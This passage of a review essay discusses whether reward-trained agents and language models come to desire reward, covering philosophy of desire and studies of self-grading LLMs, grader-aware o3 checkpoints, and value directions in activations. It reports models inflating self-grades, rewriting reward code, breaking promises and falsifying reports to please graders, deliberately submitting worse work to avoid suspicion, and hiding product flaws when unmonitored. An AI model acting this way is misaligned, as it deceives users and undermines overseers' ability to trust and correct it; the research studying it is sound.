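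The argument does not settle exactly what the agent wants. The number in the camera image also matches a signal in a wire and a value in the computer's memory. Cohen's interviewers ask why the agent wouldn't just change the value in memory. Cohen answers that the agent would still have to stop people from switching it off, so it would need to take control either way. He may be right about what the agent would do, but his answer leaves open which of the three the agent would care about if it could separate them.

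### A planner whose desires something else edits

Byrnes doubts that a planner that learns from reward will usually aim at reward. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021), he considers systems that learn a model of the world and plan with it, as he thinks people do. Such a planner observes only the rewards it actually receives and cannot apply its reward function to an imagined future. It therefore scores plans with an estimate learned from those rewards, in place of R_t or R_now.

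He pictures the system as an agent with desires and a little demon that edits them. If the agent has 10 points of desire for something that brings a reward of −5, the demon lowers the desire. The demon is a simple learning rule that doesn't understand the world, so it adjusts the value of whatever the agent had in mind at the time. Together they maximise reward, but the agent itself plans to get the things it has come to desire.

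An agent might come to want the reward signal itself. Byrnes says an agent has a *weak wireheading drive* if it wants more reward, other things being equal, and a *strong* one if it wants nothing else. He thinks the strong kind is less likely, because other things also get credit for unexpected rewards. If credit goes mainly to what comes just before a reward, the signal also arrives slightly too late to get much of it.

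Learning about the signal later may not make it desirable either. Suppose a child has learned that candy brings a reward of 1, and years later she reads that candy works by causing certain signals in her brain. By then the prediction error when she eats candy is 1 − 1 = 0, so there is nothing to correct, and the thought of brain signals gains no value. This is the same effect as blocking in rats.

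The learned estimate can also oppose the reward function. In *Reward Function Design*, a later post, Byrnes returns to people who avoid drugs that their brains would find very rewarding. Some go further and take naltrexone for opioid addiction or disulfiram for alcoholism, which he describes as editing their own reward function to agree with their values. They tamper with the function to reduce their reward. Tampering is therefore poor evidence that an agent desires reward unless we also know whether the agent would raise or lower the signal, and why.

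In 2021 Byrnes wrote that a robot might or might not want to seize a reward button. In *Reward button alignment*, he describes how he thinks people could make a planner with a brain-like design want someone to press the button. The planner should already understand the world well, and its other sources of reward should be weak or absent. It should experience a few presses and see each one on video just before the reward arrives. He expects the planner to then want button presses much as an addict wants a drug.

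Even this planner would want an event that it can see and reliably precedes the signal, which need not be the same as wanting the signal. Byrnes says it is hard to predict what the planner would do if it gained power. It might force people to press the button, build a robot to press it, or build more buttons. Each of these would reflect a different goal, and the planner's training would not have distinguished between those goals, just as CoinRun's levels did not distinguish the coin from the wall.

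### Reward as evidence of value

Byrnes distinguishes the signal that teaches the planner from what the planner aims at. De Font-Reaulx reaches a similar conclusion from what he calls the puzzle of reward. To fill both roles the standard theory gives reward, something in people would have to be simple enough for the brain to produce innately and also be what people ultimately try to achieve. He argues that nothing meets both demands.

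One proposal, which de Font-Reaulx calls *nativism*, is that reward consists of signals that certain things, such as high-calorie food, sex and injury, trigger innately. These signals are well suited to teaching. But if they are also what we aim at, then we pursue science and love only to get them, and the best life would consist of pressing a button that produced as many as possible. De Font-Reaulx objects that we regard such behaviour, like compulsively scrolling through bad news, as pathological, and that we can resist it on reflection.

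The other proposal is that reward is success in achieving acquired goals, such as proving a theorem or seeing our children flourish. These are plausible aims, but de Font-Reaulx argues that the proposal leads to a regress. Acquiring a new ultimate goal looks like a kind of learning, and learning needs a target, which the goal was supposed to provide. He adds that wanting to prove a theorem and responding to calories are too different to play the same role.

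The objection to nativism works only if the innate signal must also be the target. Byrnes, like Turner, can accept that simple innate signals teach us while denying that we aim at them. On his account, the things we come to want may have nothing in common except the learning that produced them. De Font-Reaulx thinks there is a common target, basic value, and that reward signals are evidence about it. In his dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value*, he compares value to weight, which people also estimate as something independent of them.

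The formal version adds a hidden quantity θ, which fixes the basic value u of each step. The learner never observes θ directly. It receives a signal o and can use the temporal-difference rule with o in place of reward. If the signal equals u on average at every step, the estimates approach the correct long-term values under the usual conditions for temporal-difference learning. Suppose a meal has a basic value of 2 and gives a signal of 1 or 3, equally often. The errors cancel out, and the estimate settles around 2. If sweetness always adds 4 to the signal, the estimate will settle around 6, and eating more sweet meals will not correct it. The standard theory is the special case in which the signal always equals u.

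An agent that reasons about its evidence would have no motive to wirehead. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that an activity has high basic value, and that a strong reward signal is nine times as likely if it does as if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, a strong signal raises the odds from 1:9 to 9:9, or a probability of 50%. But if she knows that an electrode would have produced the signal in either case, the probability stays at 10%. Creating such signals on purpose would be like planting false evidence to deceive herself.

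This protection depends on knowing where the signal came from and being able to discount it. The temporal-difference rule cannot do this on its own, and a learner that used only this rule would come to value the electrode, much as the rats seem to have done. People can discount the signal only some of the time. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who wants a donut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less. An addict, however, may know why a drug feels compelling and still crave it. De Font-Reaulx could compare this to an optical illusion, which still looks real after we know the trick, but few illusions influence behavior as much.

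De Font-Reaulx's notion of basic value may also reintroduce the problem he finds in nativism. On his view, every motivation aims at the same thing, so a father who wants his child to do well is pursuing expected basic value. De Font-Reaulx can reply that the father judges his child's welfare to have basic value and does not see it as a means to basic value, just as someone who judges a stone to be heavy does not see the stone as a means to weight. This reply seems right, but it makes the theory harder to distinguish from the view that the father wants several different things and can compare them.

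The two accounts differ more clearly on how an agent should react when learning changes its desires. Byrnes's agent would by default try to stop the demon from editing its desires, because the edit would leave its present ones unfulfilled. An agent that seeks basic value, like the agent in the grid that goes to find the user, should welcome accurate signals even if they change what it wants now. Byrnes observes that people react in both ways. He would not mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind very much if his brain gradually made him stop loving his children. De Font-Reaulx could say that we would distrust any signal that led us to stop loving our children, although that doesn't seem to be the only reason most parents would mind.

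### Language models that grade themselves

A language model that marks its own work can reach its reward more easily than a robot can. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. An automatic measure called ROUGE scored the summaries, and the other two tasks had correct answers.

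Each model trained under three conditions:

- **Control.** The model gave an answer, and its reward was the external score.
- **Honest.** The model also graded its answer between 0 and 1, but the grade had no effect on its reward.
- **Selfgrade.** The model's own grade was its reward.

The last two conditions used the same request for a grade, so comparing them shows the effect of rewarding the grade. Training used REINFORCE for 500 rounds, cycling through 100 examples of each task.

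The effect was largest for summaries. With Llama in the Selfgrade condition, reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. *Grade inflation*, the average grade minus average accuracy, was about 0.92 for summaries in the Selfgrade condition and about 0.20 for film reviews. Mistral also inflated its grades for arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right.

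In the Honest condition, where grades earned no reward, inflation was still about 0.55 for summaries, though close to zero or negative for the other tasks. Africa and Ting interpret this as overconfidence. An inflated grade alone therefore does not show that a model is responding to reward, let alone that it wants reward. The evidence that it responds to reward is the additional inflation in the Selfgrade condition.

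Africa and Ting also prove that inflating the grade is the best policy in such a set-up. If honest work earns at most r per step and a top grade always earns 1, each honest step earns at least 1 − r less than an inflated one, or at least 0.8 less when r is 0.2. The proof would explain the behaviour of a signal planner, which would compare the two options and choose the one with more reward. But REINFORCE can produce the same behaviour in a model that makes no such comparison.

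### A desire for reward or a reinforced action

REINFORCE in this experiment subtracts a running average of past rewards, b, from each new reward. With g for the grade, the Selfgrade update is:

θ ← θ + α × (g − b) × (∇ log π(answer) + ∇ log π(grade))

Suppose a model at first gives itself 0.5 and 1 equally often, so that b is 0.75. After a grade of 1, g − b is 0.25 and the update makes that grade more likely; after a grade of 0.5, g − b is −0.25 and the update makes that grade less likely. The update also makes the answer more or less likely along with its grade, however good or bad the answer was, so training favours accuracy only if the model happens to give better answers higher grades. Once the model always gives itself 1, b approaches 1 too, and learning nearly stops.

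This explains the main result without assuming that the models want reward. It also explains why the models found the loophole so easily, whereas the robot might never have pressed its button. A model that grades its own work will sometimes give a high grade anyway, so the rewarded action occurs from the start of training.

Turner's definition also requires that the models would choose reward over the task, and the experiment does not show this. A model could write a good summary and still give itself full marks, and Mistral came close to doing this in arithmetic. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat doing the task well and grading themselves highly as separate sources of reward. Llama may have written poor summaries only because training no longer rewarded good ones more than bad ones.

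A devaluation test could help separate the two explanations. Researchers could stop the training, tell the model that low grades now earn the reward, and ask for more summaries. A model that wanted reward and believed them would start giving itself low grades, while one with only a reinforced habit would keep giving high grades, like the rats that had made 500 rewarded presses. Even if the model switched to low grades, it might only be following what sounded like an instruction. To control for this, the researchers could tell it that low grades earned something else, such as a donation to a museum.

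In the Selfgrade condition, the reward comes from the model's own assessment, unlike the corridor program's reward. If the model's early grades partly reflect how good it thinks its answers are, then representing an answer as good contributes to the learning signal, and the original reward theory unexpectedly seems to imply that the model wants to give good answers. Training then removes this desire by making the grade the same whatever the model thinks of the answer. Pober's theory requires an expectation of reward, and the only explicit one here is the running average b, which belongs to the training program.

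In a study reported in 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained language models on tasks with increasingly serious loopholes, which the models could exploit by flattering users or altering a checklist. They then gave the models access to code that calculated their reward, in a setting the models had not trained in, and the models occasionally rewrote it. Training had never rewarded that edit, so it was not a reinforced action in the simple sense that a grade of 1 was. But training had rewarded similar edits, and a general tendency to change whatever record makes the work look successful would lead the models to rewrite the code without any desire for the number it returns.

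## OpenAI's o3 in training: acting on beliefs about the grader

Many language models learn to write code from a *grader*, a program that scores each answer, for example by running tests on it. A model trained this way might want to solve the problem, or it might want the grader's approval. As long as the grader approves only of good solutions, a model with either aim writes the same code and earns the same reward. In CoinRun, experimenters could separate two possible aims by moving the coin. Researchers can't move a grader's approval, but they can change what a model believes the grader approves of and see whether its behavior changes to match.

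In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research measured reward-seeking in o3, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. They used *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved at different points in its training. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A high score alone does not make a model reward-seeking. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to go round in circles hitting targets for points, but it did not represent a grader.

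### Reasoning about graders

The written reasoning of models like o3 often mentions graders. In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined a stretch of reinforcement learning meant to improve o3's abilities, before any safety training. During it, o3 reasoned more and more about feedback and oversight outside the scenario in its prompt, both in tests of ability and in tests of good behavior. In a scenario with an incentive to falsify a log, such reasoning became more common though the total amount of reasoning hardly changed. In another, while working out what to tell a safety board, o3 wrote that "we only care about grade for this conversation".

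Remarks like this are hard to interpret because the reasoning is long, keeps returning to the same possibilities, and often fits several explanations of what the model finally does. The reasoning can also be about avoiding suspicion rather than getting the best score. Højmark and colleagues mention a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

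A model may also take its grader into account without writing anything about it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic also tested whether awareness of being graded affects behavior. When researchers suppressed patterns of activity associated with being graded, the model showed fewer of the habits that its graders encouraged and earned less reward. However, the habits were mostly about style and presentation, and most of the awareness seemed to be a passive belief that someone would grade the work. Suppressing a belief can alter behavior without changing any desire, as when subtracting the "cheese vector" made the maze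 network act as though it could not see the cheese. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the o3 study, accordingly treats Anthropic's results as evidence of grader awareness and not as direct measurements of reward-seeking.

### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

To change a model's beliefs, Højmark and colleagues used *synthetic document finetuning*, which continues the model's training on invented documents that treat a false claim as true. Writing in the prompt that the grader rewards a certain style would be easier, but a capable model may suspect a trick and do whatever it thinks the tester hopes to see. For each claim, they used about 4,600 documents, including meeting transcripts, style guides and news articles. These documents described only what someone rewards or prefers. If they had also shown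 AI systems acting on these preferences, the model might have just imitated those systems.

In early experiments each model learned about one party's preference, and the results were misleading. Suppose a model learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, and starts using them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too and be trying to please them. Højmark and colleagues call this inference *belief transfer*, and they observed it in a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After training on documents about a fictional European law that favoured comprehensions, the model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, so it used them. The effect was roughly the same size whichever party the documents described, so it could not show whom the model was trying to please.

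The solution was to give each model two parties with opposite preferences. One copy learns that the grader rewards comprehensions while users prefer explicit loops. A second copy learns the reverse. Both then do the same programming tasks, with no mention of anyone's preferences in the prompt, and the researchers calculate:

gap = (rate of comprehensions in the first copy) − (rate of comprehensions in the second copy)

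A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 1, and one that always follows users has a gap of −1. A model that favors comprehensions for their own sake uses them equally often in both copies, so its gap is 0.

Højmark and colleagues also tested conflicts between the grader's preference and that of OpenAI's leadership, and between the grader's preference and the fictional European law. They repeated the procedure with two other style choices (single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors). They chose these features because neither option is more correct than the other, so a model that only wants working code has little reason to prefer either.

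### Models with known targets

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models whose aims they thought they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, each version favoured the party it had been trained to please. For example, when the grader-pleasing version had to choose between the grader and the user, the gap was 81 percentage points in the grader's favour.

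The user-pleasing version did less well, leaning slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks when the grader and user conflicted. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the training rather than the measurement, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and this version had learned its role least reliably. The gap still moved towards users in all four sets, which supports their explanation and suggests that the method is better at detecting changes in a model than at establishing whom it favours overall.

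A more independent check came from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, which had trained two models on programming tasks that they could pass by editing the tests. Both learned to cheat. In gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favour of the grader on comprehensions rose from 33 points before this training to 86 after it. In Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 points to 15, which fits Redwood's impression that Kimi had a weaker tendency to cheat.

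The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, and using list comprehensions does not help a model cheat. If the model had learned only to change test files, that would not explain why its coding style changed. The result is some of the best evidence that training can produce a general tendency to act on beliefs about the grader, at least in a model whose training openly rewarded cheating.

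### Keeping a promise when the grader rewards honesty

Højmark and colleagues also gave o3 a choice with more at stake than style. The model has to complete a programming task that requires a file-editing tool, but it can get the tool only by promising a supervisor never to use it. It must then either break the promise or leave the task unfinished.

One copy of each checkpoint trained on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task done. The copies broke their promise at these rates:

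| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Differences in percentage points can be misleading near 0% or 100%, where there is little room for a rate to move. For their coding-style tests, Højmark and colleagues therefore compare *log-odds*. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A rise from 50% to 59% multiplies the odds by about 1.4, while a rise from 1% to 10% multiplies them by 11, although both are rises of 9 points. The same calculation for the promises gives:

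early gap = ln[(0.40/0.60) / (0.24/0.76)] = ln 2.11 ≈ 0.75

late gap = ln[(0.87/0.13) / (0.09/0.91)] = ln 67.7 ≈ 4.2

Compared with the opposite belief, the belief that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 in the late one.

The late results count against several simple accounts of what the model wanted. If it had cared only about finishing the task, it would have broken the promise under both beliefs, and if it had cared only about honesty, it would have kept it under both. If it had wanted mainly to please OpenAI's leadership, the two rates would have been reversed. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a clear example, the model recalled that the leadership condemned broken commitments. It then decided that the grader would not pass an honest admission of failure, and made the promise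 intending to break it.

In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking to well below its rate before o3 saw them. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made the model more honest regardless of what it believed about the grader. In the late checkpoint, the 87% rate was close to the original, and the main change was that the model became honest once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

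The documents also described situations much like the test, in which a rule obstructed a task, so the model did not have to generalize its new belief much. In a second test, the same copies could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report. The difference in behavior between copies with different beliefs was again small in the early checkpoint and large in the late one.

### The trend during training

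The coding-style tests cover more of o3's training. Højmark and colleagues took four checkpoints and trained 36 copies of each, one for every combination of three styles, six pairs of parties and two directions. They measured the copies' style in 14 sets of programming tasks. Averaged over all 14, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoint against each of the three rivals, with an estimated probability of almost 1 that the growth was real. Gaps between other parties, such as users and the leadership, changed much less, so it is unlikely that o3 had simply become more obedient to whatever its documents described.

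The rise was clear in short Python tasks, but in tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the gap between grader and users probably shrank.

Later checkpoints might also have had a larger gap because they reasoned for longer or recalled the documents better. Højmark and colleagues still found the rise when they compared answers with similar amounts of reasoning. Because the late checkpoint mentioned the documents' claims more often, the researchers also repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled the claims correctly. The gap still rose, but this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on the ten sets of tasks added to the original four.

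In the original four sets, o3's reasoning hardly ever mentioned the rival's preference. So the model often considered only the grader rather than weighing it against users, which makes the word "sides" too strong for many of the answers.

It need not count against a desire for approval, though, since people also tend to think of what matters to them. The versions of gpt-oss-120b with known targets showed a similar bias, so what a model recalls may depend partly on whom it has learned to please. When Højmark and colleagues asked the leadership-pleasing version which style European law preferred, it gave the right answer only 27% of the time. A copy trained on the same documents about the law, but not on the rival documents about the leadership, was right every time. In some of the wrong answers, the model recalled both preferences and then gave the leadership's anyway.

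Højmark and colleagues got a different result from a simpler version of the experiment, in which they stated the conflicting preferences in the prompt. Both the early and the late checkpoint tended to favour the grader's preference, but the late one did not do so more consistently. Under some arrangements of the prompt, the early checkpoint had the larger gap. The researchers think the late checkpoint was more likely to treat the prompt as a test, which made the link between the stated preference and its answer less clear. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general.

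Both explanations are plausible, but part of the case for distrusting the prompts is that they did not show the increase Højmark and colleagues expected. That expectation cannot also count as evidence for the increase. The claim that reward-seeking grew during training therefore rests mainly on the invented documents and a single training run.

It is uncertain how deeply models absorb such documents. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating on tasks as compatible with good behavior, because it helps developers find flaws in their tests. They hoped the documents would keep a model that learns to cheat from behaving badly in other ways, but the documents did not do this. Shallow beliefs would probably make Højmark and colleagues' gaps too small, and would not easily explain why the gaps grew mainly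 when the grader was involved. But they make a gap near zero hard to interpret, since the model may not care about the grader or may not have taken the documents seriously.

### Reward hints against instructions

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (March 2026) describes a simpler test of checkpoints from the same stretch of o3's training. The model is told to output one kind of number, but a stray line in the prompt hints that an odd number will earn reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one, across different wordings of the instructions.

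When the experimenters changed the label from "reward" to something undesirable, such as "cost" or "loss", the model stopped following the hint, which suggests that it hadn't followed it only because it stood out in such a short prompt. With "score" or "grade", the model followed the hint increasingly often as training went on. Changing the label resembles the devaluation experiments with rats, because the number stayed the same and only its apparent value changed. The late checkpoint also worked for its reward. When the experimenters wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language, the model decoded it by reasoning alone and then acted on it.

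Warnings reduced this behavior but did not eliminate it. The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt described doing so as misaligned or said that a person would read its reasoning if it disobeyed the user. In some of these cases, it decided that the threat was a bluff.

The finished o3, which had been through safety training, followed the hint less often than the late checkpoint. It is unclear whether safety training removed the tendency or taught the model when to hide it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that in the log scenario, reasoning about oversight appeared in 54.9% of the late checkpoint's answers and 2.7% of the finished model's, and falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. But in an impossible programming task, reasoning about oversight fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. They could not yet tell whether the model in the log scenario had better reasons for behaving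 well or had stopped writing its reasons down.

### Wanting approval for itself or as a means

A model might want a grader's approval for its own sake, or because a low score would lead its developers to retrain it, which would threaten something else it wants. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking covers both cases. As long as the model believes that someone is grading it and that the grade matters, either desire leads it to do what it thinks the grader rewards.

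Whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else matters for safety. In the first case, it is dangerous mainly where graders make mistakes or nobody is grading. In the second, its good behavior conceals a further aim, which it may act on once graders no longer have power over it.

In the discussion below the toy test, one of the researchers involved objects to the common view that late o3 was "just" after reward on the task in front of it, and thinks the correct conclusion is "we can't tell what it is". Normally, one could look for situations where a model with a hidden aim would lie about it and a simple reward-seeker would not. But o3 answered almost any question about reward with long speculation about what the testers wanted it to think, which could support nearly any interpretation.

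A commenter replied that the toy test already works as an honesty test. A model protecting a secret aim would be foolish to disobey the user for a trivial reward, because its developers would notice and might change it. Only a model that cared about little beyond the immediate reward would disobey the user so openly.

The researcher answered that this assumes the model saw openness as a disadvantage. Late o3 had not yet been through safety training, so it had not learned to appear well behaved. It could also have reasoned, probably correctly, that nobody retrains a model from scratch over an odd number. And a model that first pursued reward as a means might later do so by habit, without thinking about the original aim. The researcher nevertheless doubts that this model had a coherent long-term plan, because it was not capable enough.

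The commenter is right that the open cheating makes a careful schemer less likely. But it is much weaker evidence against a model that pursues reward partly from habit and partly for reasons that vary by task. Such a model may not fit either category, just as a person who has worked for money for a long time may no longer be able to say whether she still wants it for what it buys.

Changing a model's beliefs could also help show whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake or only to avoid retraining. Researchers could train one copy on documents in which developers use the grader's scores to decide how to retrain the model, and another on documents in which the grader scores every answer but nobody uses the scores. The second copy should lose interest in approval if it wanted it only to avoid retraining. It should keep seeking approval if it wants it for its own sake, although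 a strong habit would produce the same result.

The closest experiment so far concerns oversight. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents to convince them that certain notices in a prompt really meant nobody was watching. In one scenario, they told Kimi K2.6 to pursue sales by any means, but only when it was confident of escaping detection. Before the training, when given a notice that monitoring was off, the model hid a product's drawbacks from a customer in only 11% of attempts. When it revealed them, it usually cited oversight or a suspected trap. After training on documents that made the notice credible, it hid the drawbacks in 90% of attempts.

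The method can therefore expose an aim that a model conceals, but in this case the researchers had supplied the aim. They had first tried 13 open-weight models, none of which reliably hid its aims without such help. Haroen and colleagues also used a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood had trained to seek reward. It did not conceal its aims by default, so they had to explain in the prompt what a model with something to hide would be expected to know. This is some evidence that a model can seek reward without a secret plan, though they warn that finding no hidden aim does not prove there is none.

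### Approval, reward and desire

The o3 results do not meet Turner's test for a reward optimizer, which requires a system to choose reward over its task and to interfere with the reward signal. When o3 broke its promise, it did so to finish the task, and when it changed its programming style, it still wrote the program. The toy test comes closer, because the model gave up what the user had asked for to get a reward, but it covers only one kind of task and involves no tampering. In some tests with access to a computer, o3 searched for the grader's files in about a quarter to a third of attempts, but finding or reading a grading script does not alter it.

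The results do suggest that one of Turner's conditions could be met. OpenAI had not instructed these checkpoints to maximise reward, and the invented documents contained no examples of AI systems doing so. If the checkpoints sought approval, ordinary training had caused it, perhaps helped by the text about AI in their training data. That would be hard to reconcile with a broad reading of Turner's 2022 essay, on which trained systems should be no more likely to care about reward than about blue walls. His argument that training does not automatically make reward a system's aim is unaffected, since the early checkpoint had also learned from reward and was much less sensitive to the grader.

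A grader's approval also differs from the reward signal, because it is a judgement about an answer and can occur outside training. Højmark and colleagues count monitors and test graders as graders, although these may send no signal to any learning rule. When they tested their copies of o3, nothing the copies wrote affected their training. Approval is thus more like the monkey's juice than its dopamine, because it was something in the world that regularly came with the signal and that the learner could represent.

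The model may have believed it was still in training and wanted approval as a way of getting the signal. Nobody seems to have tested this, which would require separating approval from the signal in the model's beliefs. Its documents could describe a fault that sends the training program a reward of zero for certain answers, however highly the grader rates them. A model that wants approval for its own sake would still give those answers, while one that wants the signal would avoid them.

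On Stalnaker's version of the action theory, there is good reason to think the late o3 checkpoint wants approval, because its actions changed when Højmark and colleagues changed its beliefs. The corridor program had no beliefs to change, whereas the late checkpoint did whatever it believed would win the grader's approval, whether that meant using a quotation mark, lying or keeping a promise.

The experiments do not fully exclude another explanation. Late o3 may have wanted to do what its task required and have treated the grader's preferences as evidence of that, much as a student consults the marking scheme to learn what an essay question means. During training, the grader was usually the best guide to how to do the task properly. The conflict with users was meant to rule this explanation out, but it can do so only when the model remembers what users prefer, and it seldom mentioned them.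 The broken promises are harder to explain this way, at least in transcripts where the model recalled that OpenAI's leadership would condemn what it was about to do.

The reward theories are harder to apply. On Arpaly and Schroeder's view, the model wants approval only if its own representation of approval contributes to a learning signal. In o3's training, a grader outside the model produced the score, and it would have given the same score whether or not the model was thinking about approval. Pober's theory requires the model to expect reward at a level below what it writes or claims to believe. Højmark and colleagues' method cannot show this because it measures only behavior. Anthropic found signs of grader awareness, but a model could show those signs if it expected a grade without expecting a good one.

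## A measure of value inside a language model, and whether it amounts to desire

Pober's theory requires an expectation of reward, which researchers can look for in a language model's *activations*, the numbers its network computes as it processes each word. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for an estimate of *value* in Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. By value they mean how likely the model's current approach is to achieve its goal.

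### A direction for being on course

The method needs text in which success comes at a known moment, so Jiang and colleagues used a guessing game. A player rewrites a series of paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as including a dash or naming a musical instrument. The player gets up to five attempts per paragraph and learns only whether each one scored +1 or −1. The criterion never changes, so once the player discovers it, they succeed at the first attempt on every later paragraph. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 300 games in Qwen's style, so the researchers could decide when the player discovered the criterion. Qwen processed the text of these games but did not play them itself.

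Suppose the criterion is a dash, and the player, who now knows this, writes "The train was late – we missed the play." The words before the dash do not yet meet the criterion and the words after it do. Jiang and colleagues averaged Qwen's activations over each set of words, subtracted the first average from the second, and averaged the result over all the games. This gives a direction v. To score a word in any other text, they measure how closely its activations h point the same way:

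score = (h · v) / (|h| × |v|)

Real activations are long lists of numbers, but this example uses only two. If the average is (1, 1) before the dash and (3, 1) after it, the direction is (2, 0). A word with activations (4, 3) scores 0.8, and one with (−3, 4) scores −0.6.

The direction worked for 25 criteria that weren't used to build it. In the best layers of the network, a randomly chosen word from after the moment of success scored higher than one from before it more than 95% of the time. Jiang and colleagues also checked which words the direction makes Qwen more likely to write. They point to encouraging phrases such as "bonus points", but the top two on the list mean "other issues" and "omission", so this evidence is mixed.

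The scores carried over to mathematics. Qwen attempted 455 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and then said whether it thought its answers were correct. The scores just before it replied were usually higher when it was confident. They were lower in solutions where it changed its mind, and they dropped sharply just before it wrote something like "Wait".

To test whether the direction affects behavior, Jiang and colleagues *steered* the model by adding a multiple of v to its activations at every word. Steering upwards made Qwen more likely to say that its answer was correct and less likely to backtrack, and steering downwards did the opposite. Steering upwards also made Qwen say yes less often when asked whether the answer was incorrect, so the effect was not just a tendency to agree. In programming tasks, steering upwards produced shorter programs with fewer explanatory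 comments.

It is less clear that the score estimates the chance of success. Correct programs scored higher on average than versions with bugs, but they outscored versions in which only the variable names had been changed, to single letters, by a wider margin. Renaming variables doesn't stop a program from working, so the score must partly reflect how normal the code looks.

### Training a preference for a word

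Jiang and colleagues then trained 50 copies of Qwen, each to pick one particular word from a short list. They used *direct preference optimization*, which takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. After training, the copies picked their word 88% of the time, up from 27%. The researchers also put each option into the model's reply and scored it. The trained word scored highest in 21% of trials before training, which is close to chance, and in 36.2% afterwards.

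The preferred words also scored higher in ordinary sentences, not only in the lists. When a copy had to use its preferred word in variable names, it wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, much as if someone had steered it upwards. Using a word it had learned to pick from a list apparently made the copy more confident about unrelated code.

These results resemble what a proponent of the revised reward theory would look for, since an internal quantity behaves like expected value and shifts when training changes what the model prefers. But the copies chose their word in 88% of trials, and that word had the highest score in only 36.2%, so they must often have chosen it when another option scored higher.

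A more direct test is to raise an option's score and see whether the model chooses it. Jiang and colleagues did this for ten words in the original Qwen, steering activations only where the word appeared in the user's list. Qwen chose the word about 38% of the time without steering, and less often when they steered strongly in either direction. Preference training also left the scores of words in the user's list almost unchanged. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the direction tracks the model's confidence in what it is writing, not how desirable an option is. Confidence and desirability can easily differ, as when a student is sure she will pass an exam she doesn't care about.

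The steering may simply have garbled the word, since pushing in either direction made Qwen less likely to choose it. Jiang and colleagues found a second direction by comparing the paragraph the player wrote after its first +1 with the successful one it wrote just before. Steering a listed word along this direction raised the rate at which Qwen chose it from 37.7% to 44.1%, so editing the prompt can influence the choice. They think this direction may represent how good something is, or how likely it is to earn the user's approval. That makes it the better candidate for desirability, though the effect is small and they tested it on only ten words. The direction might also represent other things that change after a first success, such as the knowledge that a guess was right.

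### Value without an object

The first direction is much like the corridor program's critic, which the actor did not use when choosing. Qwen's score does influence one kind of choice, whether to carry on or start again. But a belief about whether one is on course would influence that choice too. A climber who becomes convinced that she is on the wrong path will turn back, but that belief doesn't explain why she wants to reach the top.

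The score also isn't directed at anything in particular. Pober identifies a desire for juice with an expectation that *juice* will be rewarding, whereas Qwen's score can be equally high whether the task is to include a dash or to solve an equation. If the model wants anything, some other part of it or the prompt must determine what it wants.

The score doesn't depend on learning from reward, either. It also rose when Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen to reproduce correct answers to school mathematics problems, though only for problems of that kind. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* describes a related result from models trained by reinforcement learning in a maze made of emoji with no obvious good or bad associations. After training, the activations for rewarded and punished paths pointed in nearly opposite directions. Steering along the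 punishment direction caused refusals, endless backtracking and negative self-reports. The same effects appeared in models that had never trained in the maze, and they largely persisted when supervised training replaced reinforcement learning.

Training with reward therefore seems to use a scale that the models already have, perhaps learned from text about how people's efforts turn out. This makes it harder to use such a scale as evidence for a reward theory of desire, because a model could have the scale without ever having received a reward.

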